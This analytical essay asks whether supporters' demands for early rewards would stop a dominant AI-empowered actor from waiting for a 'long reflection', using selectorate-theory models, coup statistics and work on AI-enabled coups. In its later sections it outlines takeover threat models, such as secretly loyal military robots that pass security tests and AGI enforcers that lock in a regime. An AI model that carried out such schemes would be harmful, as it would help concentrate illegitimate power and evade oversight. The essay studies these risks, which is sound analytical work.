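# How supporters' demands for early rewards could keep a dominant AI actor from waiting for moral reflection

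## The proposal to wait, and the supporters who may not

The long reflection is a proposed period of moral deliberation that would begin after humanity had brought the gravest threats to its survival under control. People would put off irreversible choices about the long-term future until they had a better idea of which future was worth choosing. The philosopher William MacAskill was describing the idea in interviews by 2018. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, discussed it in part of a chapter of *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill returned to it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

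Most of this writing describes humanity as a whole waiting, which leaves out the case where a single government, company or person gains decisive power through AI. That actor might sincerely want to wait, but have gained power with the help of staff, investors, officials or allied states who expect something in return. A general who kept the army loyal, for example, may not accept three hundred years of deliberation before being rewarded. If such supporters can insist on early rewards, and some of those rewards are hard to take back, many of the questions meant for deliberation may be settled before it begins.

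### What would wait and what would carry on

Ord's version of the long reflection, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), is milder than the name suggests. He guesses that centuries of reflection, or more, would be worthwhile before humanity commits itself to one vision of the future, but he expects life and progress in most areas to continue meanwhile. He compares it to the Renaissance, which lasted centuries and spanned many fields. Actions that could plausibly fix large parts of humanity's future course would wait, and settling other galaxies is the clearest example. People would not have to finish the whole inquiry before each such step, but they would need to be confident enough about the broad shape of what they are aiming at. Even for a terrible option like deliberate extinction, Ord leans towards a delay or a large supermajority rather than an outright ban,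 because a ban would itself permanently close off a choice.

The case for waiting is that people may be seriously wrong about morality without knowing it. In 2018 MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery. People today are probably making mistakes of the same size, and a civilisation that spread to the stars before reflecting would take those mistakes along. Delay seems a small sacrifice by comparison. MacAskill reasoned that if humanity's descendants may be around for billions of years, ten thousand years of debate is like a person taking a few minutes to think before choosing a career. In another interview that year he suggested perhaps a million years. Delays like these are short for a civilisation that lasts billions of years, but a sixty-year-old minister could not expect to live to the end of one.

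*What We Owe the Future* describes the waiting society in more detail. In the main passages, quoted in the critical forum essay *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, many centuries pass before anyone spreads across the stars, cultures vary widely, and migration is fairly free, because where people choose to move is some evidence of which societies are better. MacAskill also wanted to stop any one culture from growing strong enough to dominate the rest by economic or military means, so his picture has no dominant power. Where one exists, reflection happens only if that power permits it, and its backers have a say in that decision. If lock-in is coming either way, MacAskill wrote in a passage quoted by Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), people should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

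### How MacAskill and Forethought revised the idea

MacAskill now writes for the research organisation Forethought, and in his later essays there he is less confident that there will be time to reflect. The most relevant is *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the fourth in the series *Better Futures*. He argues there that events within the lifetimes of people alive today could well set the course of the very long-term future, whether or not anyone has reflected first.

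MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Under this definition, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. MacAskill points out that this is a matter of degree. The definition also covers rulers who could change course but never will, which he regards as one of the central cases.

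Finnveden and his co-authors also explained how AGI might make lock-in possible, and MacAskill retells the argument. In his version, one power or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, and puts the AGI in charge of military and police machines, which also watch for attempts to build disloyal ones. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy the system. As the working copies learn and drift, it reloads the original to check them, as if a court could summon Madison and Hamilton and ask what they had meant. Past regimes had no equivalent, because their founders died and their heirs had ideas of their own.

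The power does not need all of this at the start. A government that can hold on for ten years may use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He says little about whom the government relies on during the first ten years. Supporters would have the most bargaining power then, because the machinery would still be unfinished and human beings would presumably still run much of the army and the data centres.

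Supporters might bargain for star systems, which MacAskill discusses at length. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever receives one first can keep it indefinitely. Even if some owners later trade, the first distribution will heavily shape the final one. Letting people keep whatever they claim first would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. MacAskill thinks large-scale settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up technology. Supporters would then have good reason to ask for star systems early because they could keep them indefinitely, which is also why it would be a bad idea to hand them over early.

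He doubts that a dictator would reflect at all. A dictator might choose to examine his values or give up power later. But moral progress often depends on having to justify oneself to people who disagree, and a dictator can avoid such people entirely.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one possible form of a "viatopia", an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. His provisional list of a viatopia's features includes keeping options open, material abundance and very low risk of catastrophe. He also warns that a society that only ever deals with its most urgent problem may pursue short-term gains at the expense of its long-term flourishing. A bigger change appears in the footnotes to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence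 society should we aim for?*, where MacAskill writes that reflection might not take very long in calendar time, given how much thinking superintelligent AI could do, and that it would be unwise to build great length into the idea. The length matters to supporters because many people would wait five years for a large enough reward, but nobody with an ordinary lifespan could wait five hundred.

### Hanson's objection

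In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) argued that irreversible change is ordinary. People make many small local choices that tend to run in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to something that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing that for centuries, he argued, would take a world government and far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People living under it would get used to a static world and come to think it proper, and if ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place forever.

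Part of this criticism does not apply to Ord, who never proposed to stop ordinary change and would hold back only the steps that could permanently set humanity's course. That reply is fair, but whether a change counts as reversible depends mostly on how hard it is to undo, and Hanson's point is that this difficulty builds up without anyone taking a step that looks momentous. Payments to supporters fit his description rather well. A later government could cancel any single land grant, tax exemption or licence for an ally, but might find it close to impossible to cancel thousands of them.

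*Long reflection*, the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on the idea, credits a further objection to Felix Stocker (2020) as well as Hanson. They argue that reducing existential risk to almost nothing would itself require large, irreversible decisions, for instance about global governance or space, that the reflection was supposed to inform. If they are right, supporters are likely to have leverage at the worst moment, when those decisions are being made, because an actor who is still trying to make the world safe still needs help.

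### Who would have to be paid

A *dominant actor* is a person, company or state whose AI gives it decisive power over everyone else, such as a government whose AI can disable any rival's weapons. Its *supporters* are the people and bodies whose cooperation it needs to win or keep that power, such as the engineers who keep its data centres running. *Spoils* are the money, property, offices, territory or privileges that it gives supporters in return for their backing, such as a governorship for a general. A *promised programme* is a policy or project that the actor pledged in order to win support, such as offering everyone life-extending treatment within ten years. Unlike spoils, a programme can benefit millions of people who did nothing to help the actor. *Lock-in* is a state of affairs in which nobody can change certain values or institutions in practice. For example, a constitution would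 be locked in if the machines that enforced it also stopped anyone from amending it.

Little appears to have been written directly about what such supporters would demand or how their demands would affect a long reflection. The closest discussion is probably Arel (2025), *Viatopia and Buy-In*, which discusses how to win over AI companies, governments and the general public. Arel separates the problem of persuading people to reflect before they make large changes that are hard to reverse from the problem of getting them to act on the result. Arel's answer to both is largely abundance, on the argument that most people are satisficers, content once they have enough, and advanced AI could give them far more than that. In his footnotes, MacAskill credits Eric Drexler with a similar argument, that for most people, getting some share of AI-driven abundance matters much more than getting a larger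 one.

That may well be true of the public. It is less convincing for the people a dominant actor depends on, who are a small and unusual group. Some of them will want things that stay scarce even amid abundance, such as command of the army or the final say over a border. Arel notes that governments face short-term political pressure, and that a country that adopted viatopia on its own might fall behind its competitors. But Arel also hopes that AI companies will return to the public benefit as their main concern once they have aligned advanced AI, which is about when their investors would expect returns.

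When Arden Koehler interviewed Ord in 2020 and asked whether the long reflection might end up looking like ordinary politics, Ord answered that it would have to meet a much higher standard than a battle settled by who holds power today. He did not say how anyone would hold the powerful to that standard. Under MichaelA's post, a reader asked what would stop people from acting on their own in the meantime. MichaelA doubted that anyone had a detailed answer, but thought a world that had made itself safe would probably have found parts of one. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* describes how the reflection could turn into ordinary politics. If the waiting period holds back economic growth, one person's gain becomes another's loss, and people put less effort into production and more into political manoeuvring for shares. They then use moral arguments to win that contest. Ord does not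 want growth to stop, so this objection applies only to a strict version of the proposal, though a ban on settling space would eventually cap growth.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, the worry comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The dominant actor depends on supporters.
2. Those supporters want payment soon.
3. Some forms of payment are hard to undo.
4. Such payments will therefore settle important matters before deliberation does.

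The argument assumes that a leader depends on supporters, and AI might end that dependence. MacAskill expects advanced technology to let leaders prevent internal rebellion unless someone deliberately limits that ability. A ruler with nothing to fear from supporters could decide freely how much to give them. Selectorate theory, a branch of political science that ties a leader's spending to the number of backers he needs, addresses how much he must give them before then.

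Supporters might want early rewards because they are impatient, or because they doubt that the actor will reward them once it no longer needs their support. Longer lives would make them less impatient but wouldn't reduce their doubt, and might increase it, since someone who expects to live for a thousand years has more to lose from a broken promise.

The "therefore" in the last line is justified only if supporters insist on lasting rewards, which the lines above it don't establish. An actor could reward them with salaries, houses and medical care, all of which Ord's version of the long reflection permits anyway, and leave every large question open. There is some reason to think supporters would insist on more. If they expect the actor to stop needing them, a grant it can revoke at will is worth little to them. They would therefore value a reward partly for its permanence, which is also what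 makes it dangerous to the reflection.

The rewards must also affect something important, and their quantity may not be the problem. In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. If a million supporters each took ten of those shares, they would use up 0.1 percent of the total, leaving ample room for bargains between people who want their share now and people content to wait. A supporter with a permanent veto over the constitution could determine far more without taking any galaxies.

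## How much a leader must pay to keep supporters

That example doesn't explain why a million supporters would settle for 0.1 percent. How much they could demand depends on how much a rival would offer them and how easily the leader could manage without any one of them. Selectorate theory is an attempt to quantify this. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith worked out the mathematical model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and gave the full account in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

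### Selectorate, coalition and goods

The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with some institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the group of selectorate members whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. In a one-party state, according to the lecture slides for the University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), the selectorate is the party membership and the winning coalition is the central committee. In a democracy, W is usually about half the voters, but it can be smaller. For example, a prime minister who needs half the seats in parliament, and half the votes in each of those seats, can govern with the support of a quarter of the electorate.

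Nobody knows who would belong to a dominant AI actor's winning coalition or its selectorate. One guess is that the coalition would be the few hundred people who run its data centres, control access to its models and command its forces, and that the selectorate would be everyone who could learn to do those jobs.

A leader can reward supporters with private goods, which go only to the people she chooses, or with public goods, which everyone enjoys. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give the example of a leader with $1,000, who could spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each citizen. If she needs ten supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, so they will prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to supporters when she needs fifty. Spoils are private goods, and many promised programmes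 are close to public goods, so an actor with a small coalition will reward its supporters mostly with spoils.

### The challenger's offer

The model is a game that repeats forever. In each round, the leader has resources R, names her coalition and announces what she will give it. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a counter-offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between the two. The leader loses power if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W people back the challenger. The challenger gets nothing if he loses, so he is willing to offer all of R. To win, he must win over at least one member of her coalition.

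The challenger's difficulty comes in later rounds. Members of the selectorate get on better with some leaders than with others, for reasons that range from friendship to ideology. The present leader has already filled her coalition with her natural allies, and everyone knows who they are. The challenger's natural allies become known only once he takes office, when he will rebuild his coalition around the people he likes best. Someone who helped him to power has only a W/S chance of a place in it. If the coalition has ten members and the selectorate a hundred, nine defectors in ten will receive one large payment and nothing afterwards.

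That fear of exclusion keeps supporters loyal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this the loyalty norm, and it lets the leader keep her supporters while paying them much less than a rival offers. The norm is stronger when W is small compared with S, because a supporter is then less likely to find a place with the next leader.

### Working out the share

Suppose that the leader pays only in private goods, that supporters value payments in proportion to their size, and that personal affinities are too small to matter. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit that arrives a round later, so a higher δ means more patience. Each supporter who stays loyal receives z every round, which is worth z/(1−δ) today.

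A supporter who defects gets an equal share of everything the challenger has, R/W, once. From the next round on, the defector has a W/S chance of receiving z each round. The supporter therefore stays if

z/(1−δ) ≥ R/W + δ(W/S)z/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by W(1−δ) and collecting the terms in z gives

Wz(1 − δW/S) ≥ (1−δ)R.

The left side contains Wz, the leader's total bill. The smallest share of her resources that she can get away with paying is therefore

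(1−δ)/(1−δW/S).

A leader with 1,000 units per round, ten supporters, a selectorate of a hundred and a discount factor of 0.9 must pay each supporter about 11 units per round, or 110 in all. Those payments make staying worth about 110 units to each supporter, after discounting. Leaving is worth about the same, because a supporter who leaves gets 100 units at once and a one-in-ten chance of about 11 in each later round, which adds roughly 10. The leader keeps the other 890 units each round for herself or for anything else she cares about.

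The table gives the leader's bill as a share of her resources for other values.

| Chance of a place with the next leader (W/S) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% | 2.0% |

Over this range, patience affects the share a leader must give her supporters far more than replaceability does. With δ at 0.9, raising W/S from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the share from 11 to 18 percent. With W/S at 0.1, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 increases it from 11 to 53 percent. The share never falls below 1−δ, however many people could replace her supporters.

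The middle column is fairly encouraging for someone who hopes that a dominant actor will wait, because the actor could keep its supporters content and still have more than four-fifths of its resources left. But that figure depends heavily on δ and on several assumptions that may not hold for such an actor.

### Why impatience raises the bill

In this model, a leader has to pay impatient supporters more than patient ones. The challenger gives away everything he has in the first round, but only the leader can offer her supporters a secure place in later rounds. Supporters who care little about later rounds put little value on that security, so she has to make up the difference in cash now. If they don't care about later rounds at all (δ = 0), she has to match the challenger's offer in full. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors remark that this result, in which patient supporters end up with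 less, runs against much of the literature on cooperation, where patience usually helps everyone.

Supporters may also discount the future because they doubt that the leader will still be in power. *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) argues that supporters are loyal because they expect the leader to last long enough to keep paying them, and that their loyalty weakens when they learn that she is seriously ill. Robert Mugabe kept the support of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years, even as the economy collapsed. They turned on him when his health declined and they began to fear that his wife would succeed him.

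If every leader in the simplified case, including any successor, has an 80 percent chance of surviving from one round to the next, the formula still holds with δ multiplied by 0.8. At W/S = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the share a leader must pay rises from 11 to about 30 percent. An actor whose dominance is still insecure would therefore have to pay more than one whose position is safe, even if its supporters were no more impatient.

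The amount an incumbent must pay also depends on the length of a round, which is how long the challenger's initial giveaway lasts before he rules like any other leader. If supporters discount future rewards by a tenth each year and the giveaway lasts one year, δ is 0.9. If it lasts ten years, δ is about 0.35 and the incumbent must pay about 67 percent. Nobody knows which length is closer to the truth for an actor that controls advanced AI, so the 11 percent figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

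### What else the result depends on

The challenger in this model can make a believable promise about the first round only. In the University of Chicago slides, which describe a single-round game, he can't make even that promise, and everyone in the selectorate has the same W/S chance of ending up in his coalition. His offer is therefore worth only R/S to each person, and with private goods alone the leader has to pay out a share W/S of her resources. When W/S is 0.1, that is 10 percent, about the same as in the repeated game at δ = 0.9. When W/S is 0.5, it is 50 percent, compared with 18 percent in the repeated game. The leader pays out far less if the game repeats and the challenger can't make a believable promise about any round, only about 1 percent at W/S = 0.1 and δ = 0.9.

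The model also treats all supporters as interchangeable, with the same tastes and equal weight. A real coalition may include someone every possible leader would need, perhaps the only engineer who understands how a weapons system recognises its commander. This person has no reason to fear exclusion, because the next leader will need the same help. In the earlier example with 1,000 units and ten supporters, the engineer could hold out for the full 100 units per round, about nine times what a replaceable colleague gets. Such people seem to merit more attention than the average payment, since a few of them could demand far more than other supporters.

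The least realistic assumption is probably that twice the payment is worth twice as much to a supporter. Suppose instead that a supporter needs four times the payment to be twice as satisfied. At W/S = 0.1, the share the leader must pay then falls from 11 to about 1.2 percent at δ = 0.9, and from 53 to about 28 percent at δ = 0.5. Arel's hope that abundance will make people easy to satisfy depends on this effect. Under the original assumption, abundance doesn't help, because a richer leader faces a challenger who can offer more, so the leader must pay the same share of a larger total. Which assumption fits better depends on whether supporters mostly want money and comfort, which lose their appeal fairly quickly as people get more of them, or things that stay scarce.

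The model also leaves out stockpiles. Each round brings new resources, and whatever the leader doesn't hand out is hers to use as she likes. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors suggest that leaders could keep some of it in reserve to help them survive a crisis. But an actor waiting for moral reflection would hold an enormous reserve of resources it had deliberately left unused, and a rival could promise to hand them out.

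Suppose this untouched reserve is worth four rounds of revenue, and a successful challenger would give it all away at once, then pay the ordinary 11 percent of revenue in each later round. At W/S = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the leader would need to spend about 51 percent of her revenue each round to keep her supporters. If the reserve were worth nine rounds, she would need slightly more than all of her revenue. This extension of the simplified case assumes that a challenger could distribute the reserve, which may be false of galaxies that nobody can reach yet. Still, it suggests that restraint could make a leader's position more expensive to hold.

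How much a leader must pay also depends on the voting rule. The formula applies when a challenger needs no more than about half the selectorate. If he needs more than that, the leader only has to keep enough people to stop him from assembling a winning coalition. If removing her takes 80 people out of 100, she needs just 21 loyal supporters, and at δ = 0.9 she can keep them for about 3 percent of her resources. A supermajority rule would therefore let a leader pay supporters less while she waits, but it would do the same for a leader who has no intention of reflecting.

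When a leader provides public goods, supporters lose less by being excluded from the coalition, because people outside it enjoy those goods too. Leaders with large coalitions therefore have to work harder, and they keep less for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors conclude that a leader would like a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in an autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections. Her supporters would prefer a small selectorate, because it makes them harder to replace. A dominant actor and its staff could well disagree in the same way over how many other people to train for the staff's jobs.

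### How dictators have lost office

Supporters can insist on rewards only if they can remove the leader, and the record since the Second World War suggests they often can. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by unconstitutional means. He could establish how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

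Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. One of his examples is Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. The pattern also holds after excluding leaders who lasted less than a year, who may have been unusually weak.

The 68 percent is a share of forced exits only. Svolik left out leaders who died naturally in office, lost an election, lost a vote in a ruling body or handed power to an heir, so his figures don't give the chance that insiders will remove any particular dictator. The figures also don't measure how well leaders rewarded their supporters. Some of the 205 may have been generous leaders whose colleagues wanted the top job.

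But the count may understate how much leaders depend on insiders, because supporters often decide whether an uprising succeeds. Svolik describes how Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania ordered his security forces to disperse protesters in 1989. After the protests spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue more generally that revolutionaries have only a limited chance unless the ruler's coalition at least stays neutral.

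Some dictators become less exposed to their allies. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten to remove them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that no such threat is believable. Their rule ends in other ways. Stalin, who went from contested to established, died of a stroke. Saddam Hussein fell to a foreign army and Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising. Svolik expects few leaders to become established, because their allies have reason to stop them first. In selectorate terms, an established autocrat has to give allies almost nothing to keep their support. Allies who can see this coming have a reason to press their demands while they can still threaten to remove the leader.

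Leaders can also respond to danger by changing the size of the coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a leader who fears an uprising tends to widen it to win over more of the public, while one who fears a coup tends to purge it. They found that the estimated risk of a revolt or coup predicted later changes in institutions at least as well as actual revolts and coups did, presumably because leaders often act before one happens. The coalition's size, W, is therefore partly the leader's choice, and a frightened leader may pay fewer people instead of spending more.

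### Tests of the theory, and a dispute over them

The researchers who proposed the theory tested it on data from many countries. They scored coalition size on a five-point scale, using existing ratings of political institutions, and compared it with dozens of outcomes. They found that larger coalitions went with higher incomes, more civil liberties, better public health and less corruption, as the theory predicts. They also argued that coalition size explained these benefits better than democracy did.

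*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) showed that much of this came from a statistical mistake in the book. Coalition size and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8. The book's analysis was meant to control for democracy, but it used only the part of democracy that coalition size and selectorate size could not predict. Every effect that coalition size and democracy might share then counted as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this method gives exactly the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out.

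When the analyses were rerun with democracy included properly, 28 of the 70 results were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. For instance, the book's estimate of how much longer people live under the largest coalitions was more than four times too large.

One of the reversals concerns the theory's prediction that leaders with larger coalitions must spend more of what they collect. Governments with larger coalitions spent a larger share of national income in the book's original analysis, but a smaller share in the corrected one. This is serious evidence against the theory but perhaps not decisive, because total government spending is a poor measure of what supporters receive. It includes plenty of things they may not care about, and leaves out bribes and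 monopolies that they care about a great deal.

*Retesting Selectorate Theory*, the reply by Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), accepted the criticism of the method and reported new tests without that method. Coalition size had the predicted effect, with statistical significance, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. Clarke and Stone had used a different measure of coalition size relative to the selectorate and found only 2 results that supported the theory and 10 significant ones that contradicted it. Because results differ so much between measures, a good deal depends on whether anyone can measure coalition size well. Morrow and his colleagues had themselves called the book's scale "crude and primitive".

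The newer measure, from 2022, uses country experts' ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that covers nearly every country since 1789. It averages four components into a continuous score from 0 to 1: how independent the election authorities are, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form or run a party, and whether power passes only within a family, an army or a ruling party. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, compared the measure with eight standard measures of regime type on 30 indicators of government policy. The new measure generally did better, including among countries that weren't democracies.

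This measure improves on five categories, but it still infers the number of supporters from institutions. *Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) measured the number more directly, by surveying about 1,000 experts on the size of the group of essential supporters in some 2,000 regimes. Autocracies with similar institutions often had coalitions of very different sizes. Military regimes usually have small ones, yet more than a tenth of the observations for military regimes scored above the typical dominant-party regime. *Behind the Throne* concludes that institutions are an unreliable guide to coalition size. One drawback of its data here is that the experts rated support for a whole regime, and a leader can fall while the regime survives.

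*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026), a recent summary of work with these data, reports that regimes with larger coalitions lasted longer, as did those that drew on more kinds of social group. For an otherwise average regime, the predicted chance of collapse in a given year fell from about 10 percent with one supporting group to under 4 percent with ten or more. This need not contradict selectorate theory, in which leaders with small coalitions find it easiest to stay in office, because a country can go through many leaders under one set of rules, as stable democracies do.

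Larger coalitions were associated with fewer collapses through popular uprisings, but not with fewer through military coups. An actor that mainly feared its own commanders could therefore spend heavily to widen its coalition and be no safer from them.

None of these studies measured how patient supporters were, although in the simplified case patience has the largest effect on how much a leader must give them. The studies mostly tested which goods governments provide, and they offer little help in choosing between a discount factor of 0.9 and one of 0.5. A dominant actor would have to give up about a tenth of its resources at 0.9 and more than half at 0.5.

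## Whether AI would free a ruler from supporters

Both of those figures rest on the assumption that a leader falls when enough supporters change sides. Supporters have that power because the leader needs them to fire on crowds, collect taxes and keep the computers running. If AI could do all of this, the leader would stay in power even if they left.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let someone seize power without the support of many people. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse, as the Romanian army eventually did in 1989. With advanced AI, a head of state might openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company might build secretly loyal military robots that pass the army's security tests and later carry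 out a coup. Or a few officials might keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) links AI to coalition size, since leaders with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could rely on far fewer supporters. But they would still have to reward the few who remained, and the total amount they gave out would hardly shrink.

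### Why a smaller coalition is not much cheaper

In the simplified case, a leader must always pay her supporters at least a share 1−δ of her resources, however small her coalition. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the leader in the earlier example paid her ten supporters 110 of her 1,000 units each round. If AI takes over nine of the ten jobs, she still has to pay the remaining supporter about 101 units. She saves only about 9 units per round unless she can automate the tenth job too, which would save her the other 101.

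A challenger who needs to win over only one person can offer that person everything he has. The ruler can therefore stop paying supporters only when no defection could remove him. Until then, a mostly automated regime costs him about as much as an ordinary one.

The last supporters a ruler still needed would probably be engineers. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) summarises an argument that he and the security expert Bruce Schneier made in *Foreign Affairs*: AI systems need people to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge whether those people are doing it honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and later auctioned off the empire.

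When IT specialists began to leave Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin gave tech workers deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. Running an AI system may take only a few engineers, but a regime can't know in advance which ones it will need, so it has to hold on to all of them. A large pool also makes each engineer easier to replace, so the regime can pay each one less.

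The weak point in this argument is how long AI will need human maintainers. Gunitsky expects that it will for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon be fully autonomous. A dominant actor would by definition have much better AI than anyone has today, so present-day staffing is a poor guide to how many people it would need once dominant, though a better guide to its needs early in its rise.

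### Gaining the lead

Until the actor has AI that can replace its supporters, almost everyone can withhold something it needs. Engineers can resign, investors can keep their money, suppliers can refuse to provide chips or electricity, and a government can forbid the project.

Legal authority may be the hardest of these for a company to do without. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes involving only the head of an AI company account for about 8 of those percentage points. The author considers these routes less likely mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The percentages rest largely on gut feeling,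 as nonplus acknowledges, but the reasoning about governments is sound enough without them.

The two largest routes on nonplus's list are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. In the second, the company supplies the models, while the politician supplies legal authority and the army. Neither could easily replace the other, so each might demand a large share of what they won.

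An episode in June 2026 suggests that AI has not yet freed its developers from the state. As Gunitsky describes it, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

Many governments depend on AI companies too. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. But OpenAI and Oracle will operate the country's main AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. The UAE would be replacing its own officials with a service that American companies run under American law. Gunitsky compares this to the foreign guards that rulers have long hired as protection against coups, like the Varangian Guard of the Byzantine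 emperors. Relying on foreign AI seems riskier, since a foreign government could have the service shut off overnight, which no foreign government could do to the Varangians.

An actor that can replace workers with AI may still need supporters who provide money and energy. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that human labour will lose most of its value as AI improves, while land, energy, computing power, factories and robots will keep theirs because powerful actors still need them. AI may therefore change who the supporters are before it reduces their number, so that the actor depends on fewer analysts and more owners of power stations. Those owners could demand a lot in return for their support while courts protect their property, but they would have much less bargaining power once the actor's own forces could seize the power stations.

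### Consolidating power

An actor with the best AI still has to use it to gain control of armies, police forces and courts. The people who can now obstruct the actor are mainly soldiers, officials and the engineers who run the actor's systems.

Rulers already use AI to watch such people and, in some jobs, to replace them. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are AI-generated and was pleased that they need no salary. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Like the UAE's plan, the minister's claim is an ambition, and it concerns clerks more than soldiers.

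Watching people is also much easier than forcing them to obey. After a camera identifies a protester, somebody has to make the arrest. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the henchmen who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

AI surveillance also has limits. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) explains that any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and that every setting has a drawback. Suppose a regime monitors a million soldiers and officials, 100 of whom are plotting against it. A sensitive setting might catch 90 of the plotters but also flag one loyal person in a hundred, or about 10,000 people. By accusing them, the ruler may create more enemies than the system finds. A cautious setting that flags one loyal person in ten thousand would produce only about 100 false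 alarms, but it might miss most of the plotters.

Supporters can also resist systems that monitor them. Gunitsky describes a Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. This is only one case, and the system was far cruder than anything a dominant actor would have. But it shows officials blocking a tool that would have weakened them, while the state still depended on them.

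Engineers could do something similar in a crisis. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future ruler who gets that information from software. Engineers who had made a deal with a challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail, without having to attack anyone.

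Armed force is probably the largest remaining obstacle to ruling without supporters. Drago and Laine expect that cheap, effective autonomous drones could make it impossible for an uprising to threaten a state. They use ancient warfare to support the idea that weapons affect how concentrated power is. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to equip mass armies, and power became less concentrated. Military robots might concentrate power if a few people controlled the factories and the software, or spread it if many groups could build them.

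Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing hard power is much more difficult than many AI safety writers suggest. He is writing about rogue AI, though. A human ruler may begin with an army and a legal right to command it, so Steckler's doubts are more relevant to a company that has neither.

### Ruling afterwards

A ruler who wins control still needs people to run the country. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson cites Ghana, where officers who staged coups needed the rest of society to cooperate. AI could replace those people too.

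Drago and Laine argue that states look after their citizens because citizens bring in revenue and can threaten a government's hold on power. AI would weaken the first reason if most revenue came from machines. They compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers gain little from educating people they don't need to tax.

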